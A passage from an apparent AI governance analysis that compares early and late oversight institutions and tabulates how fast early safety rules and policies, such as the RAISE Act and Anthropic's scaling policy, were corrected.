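The comparison favors the late body in one way, because it assumes that designers with no earlier institution to learn from would have a 0.9 chance of a good fit. CAISSI's part in the October guidance suggests otherwise. If the chance were only 0.7, the late body's total would fall to 7.3 even if it were ready in time, the same total as for an early body redesigned one generation too late.

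The calculation favors the early body in one respect, because it omits the cost of running that body through four harmless generations. False reassurance would also hurt the early body more than the late one. If a badly fitting institution has a multiplier of −1 instead of 0.5, an early body that never changes scores 4, while a late one that misses a generation scores 5.4. An early institution that its founders cannot correct may then be worse than one that arrives late.

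### How quickly people corrected the early designs

The corrections on record took between two months and a year.

| Fault or change | Time taken | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open internet access in UK AISI's hacking tests | 65 days from the accident to resuming most tests | Stricter |
| Changes to New York's RAISE Act | 98 days from signature to amendment | Lower fines, narrower reach |
| No compulsory audit in California's law | About nine months, and only in Illinois | Stricter |
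| Unreachable security targets in Anthropic's RSP | About a year from Karnofsky's first push | Looser, with more disclosure |

If a model generation lasts about six months, only the first two corrections would fit inside one. Four cases are too few for a general rule, but the order of speed is roughly the reverse of what Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct would suggest. Anthropic could have rewritten its policy in an afternoon, whereas New York needed a vote. New York still moved faster because the governor had negotiated the changes with lawmakers and the law had not yet taken effect, while many people had already relied on Anthropic's old promise.

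UK AISI fixed its problem fastest, partly because the accident made the fault unmistakable. Its staff could also change their working methods without asking anyone to give up a promise. This supports building capacity early, though the fix came only after the accident.

The table also shows why speed alone is a poor measure. Two of the four changes loosened a rule, and a company that can quickly repair its policy can also quickly weaken it. SB 53's 30-day rule does not distinguish repairs from weakening, because a company can make either kind of change to its framework, rely on the new version the same day, and publish its reasons later.

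A better rule would let a developer tighten a safeguard immediately but require an outside reviewer to examine the developer's reasons before it loosened one. Developers could have included this rule in the first scaling policies in 2023 without knowing which dangers would come first. It would have slowed some good changes, including Anthropic's removal of targets it could not meet, and few reviewers had the necessary experience at the time.
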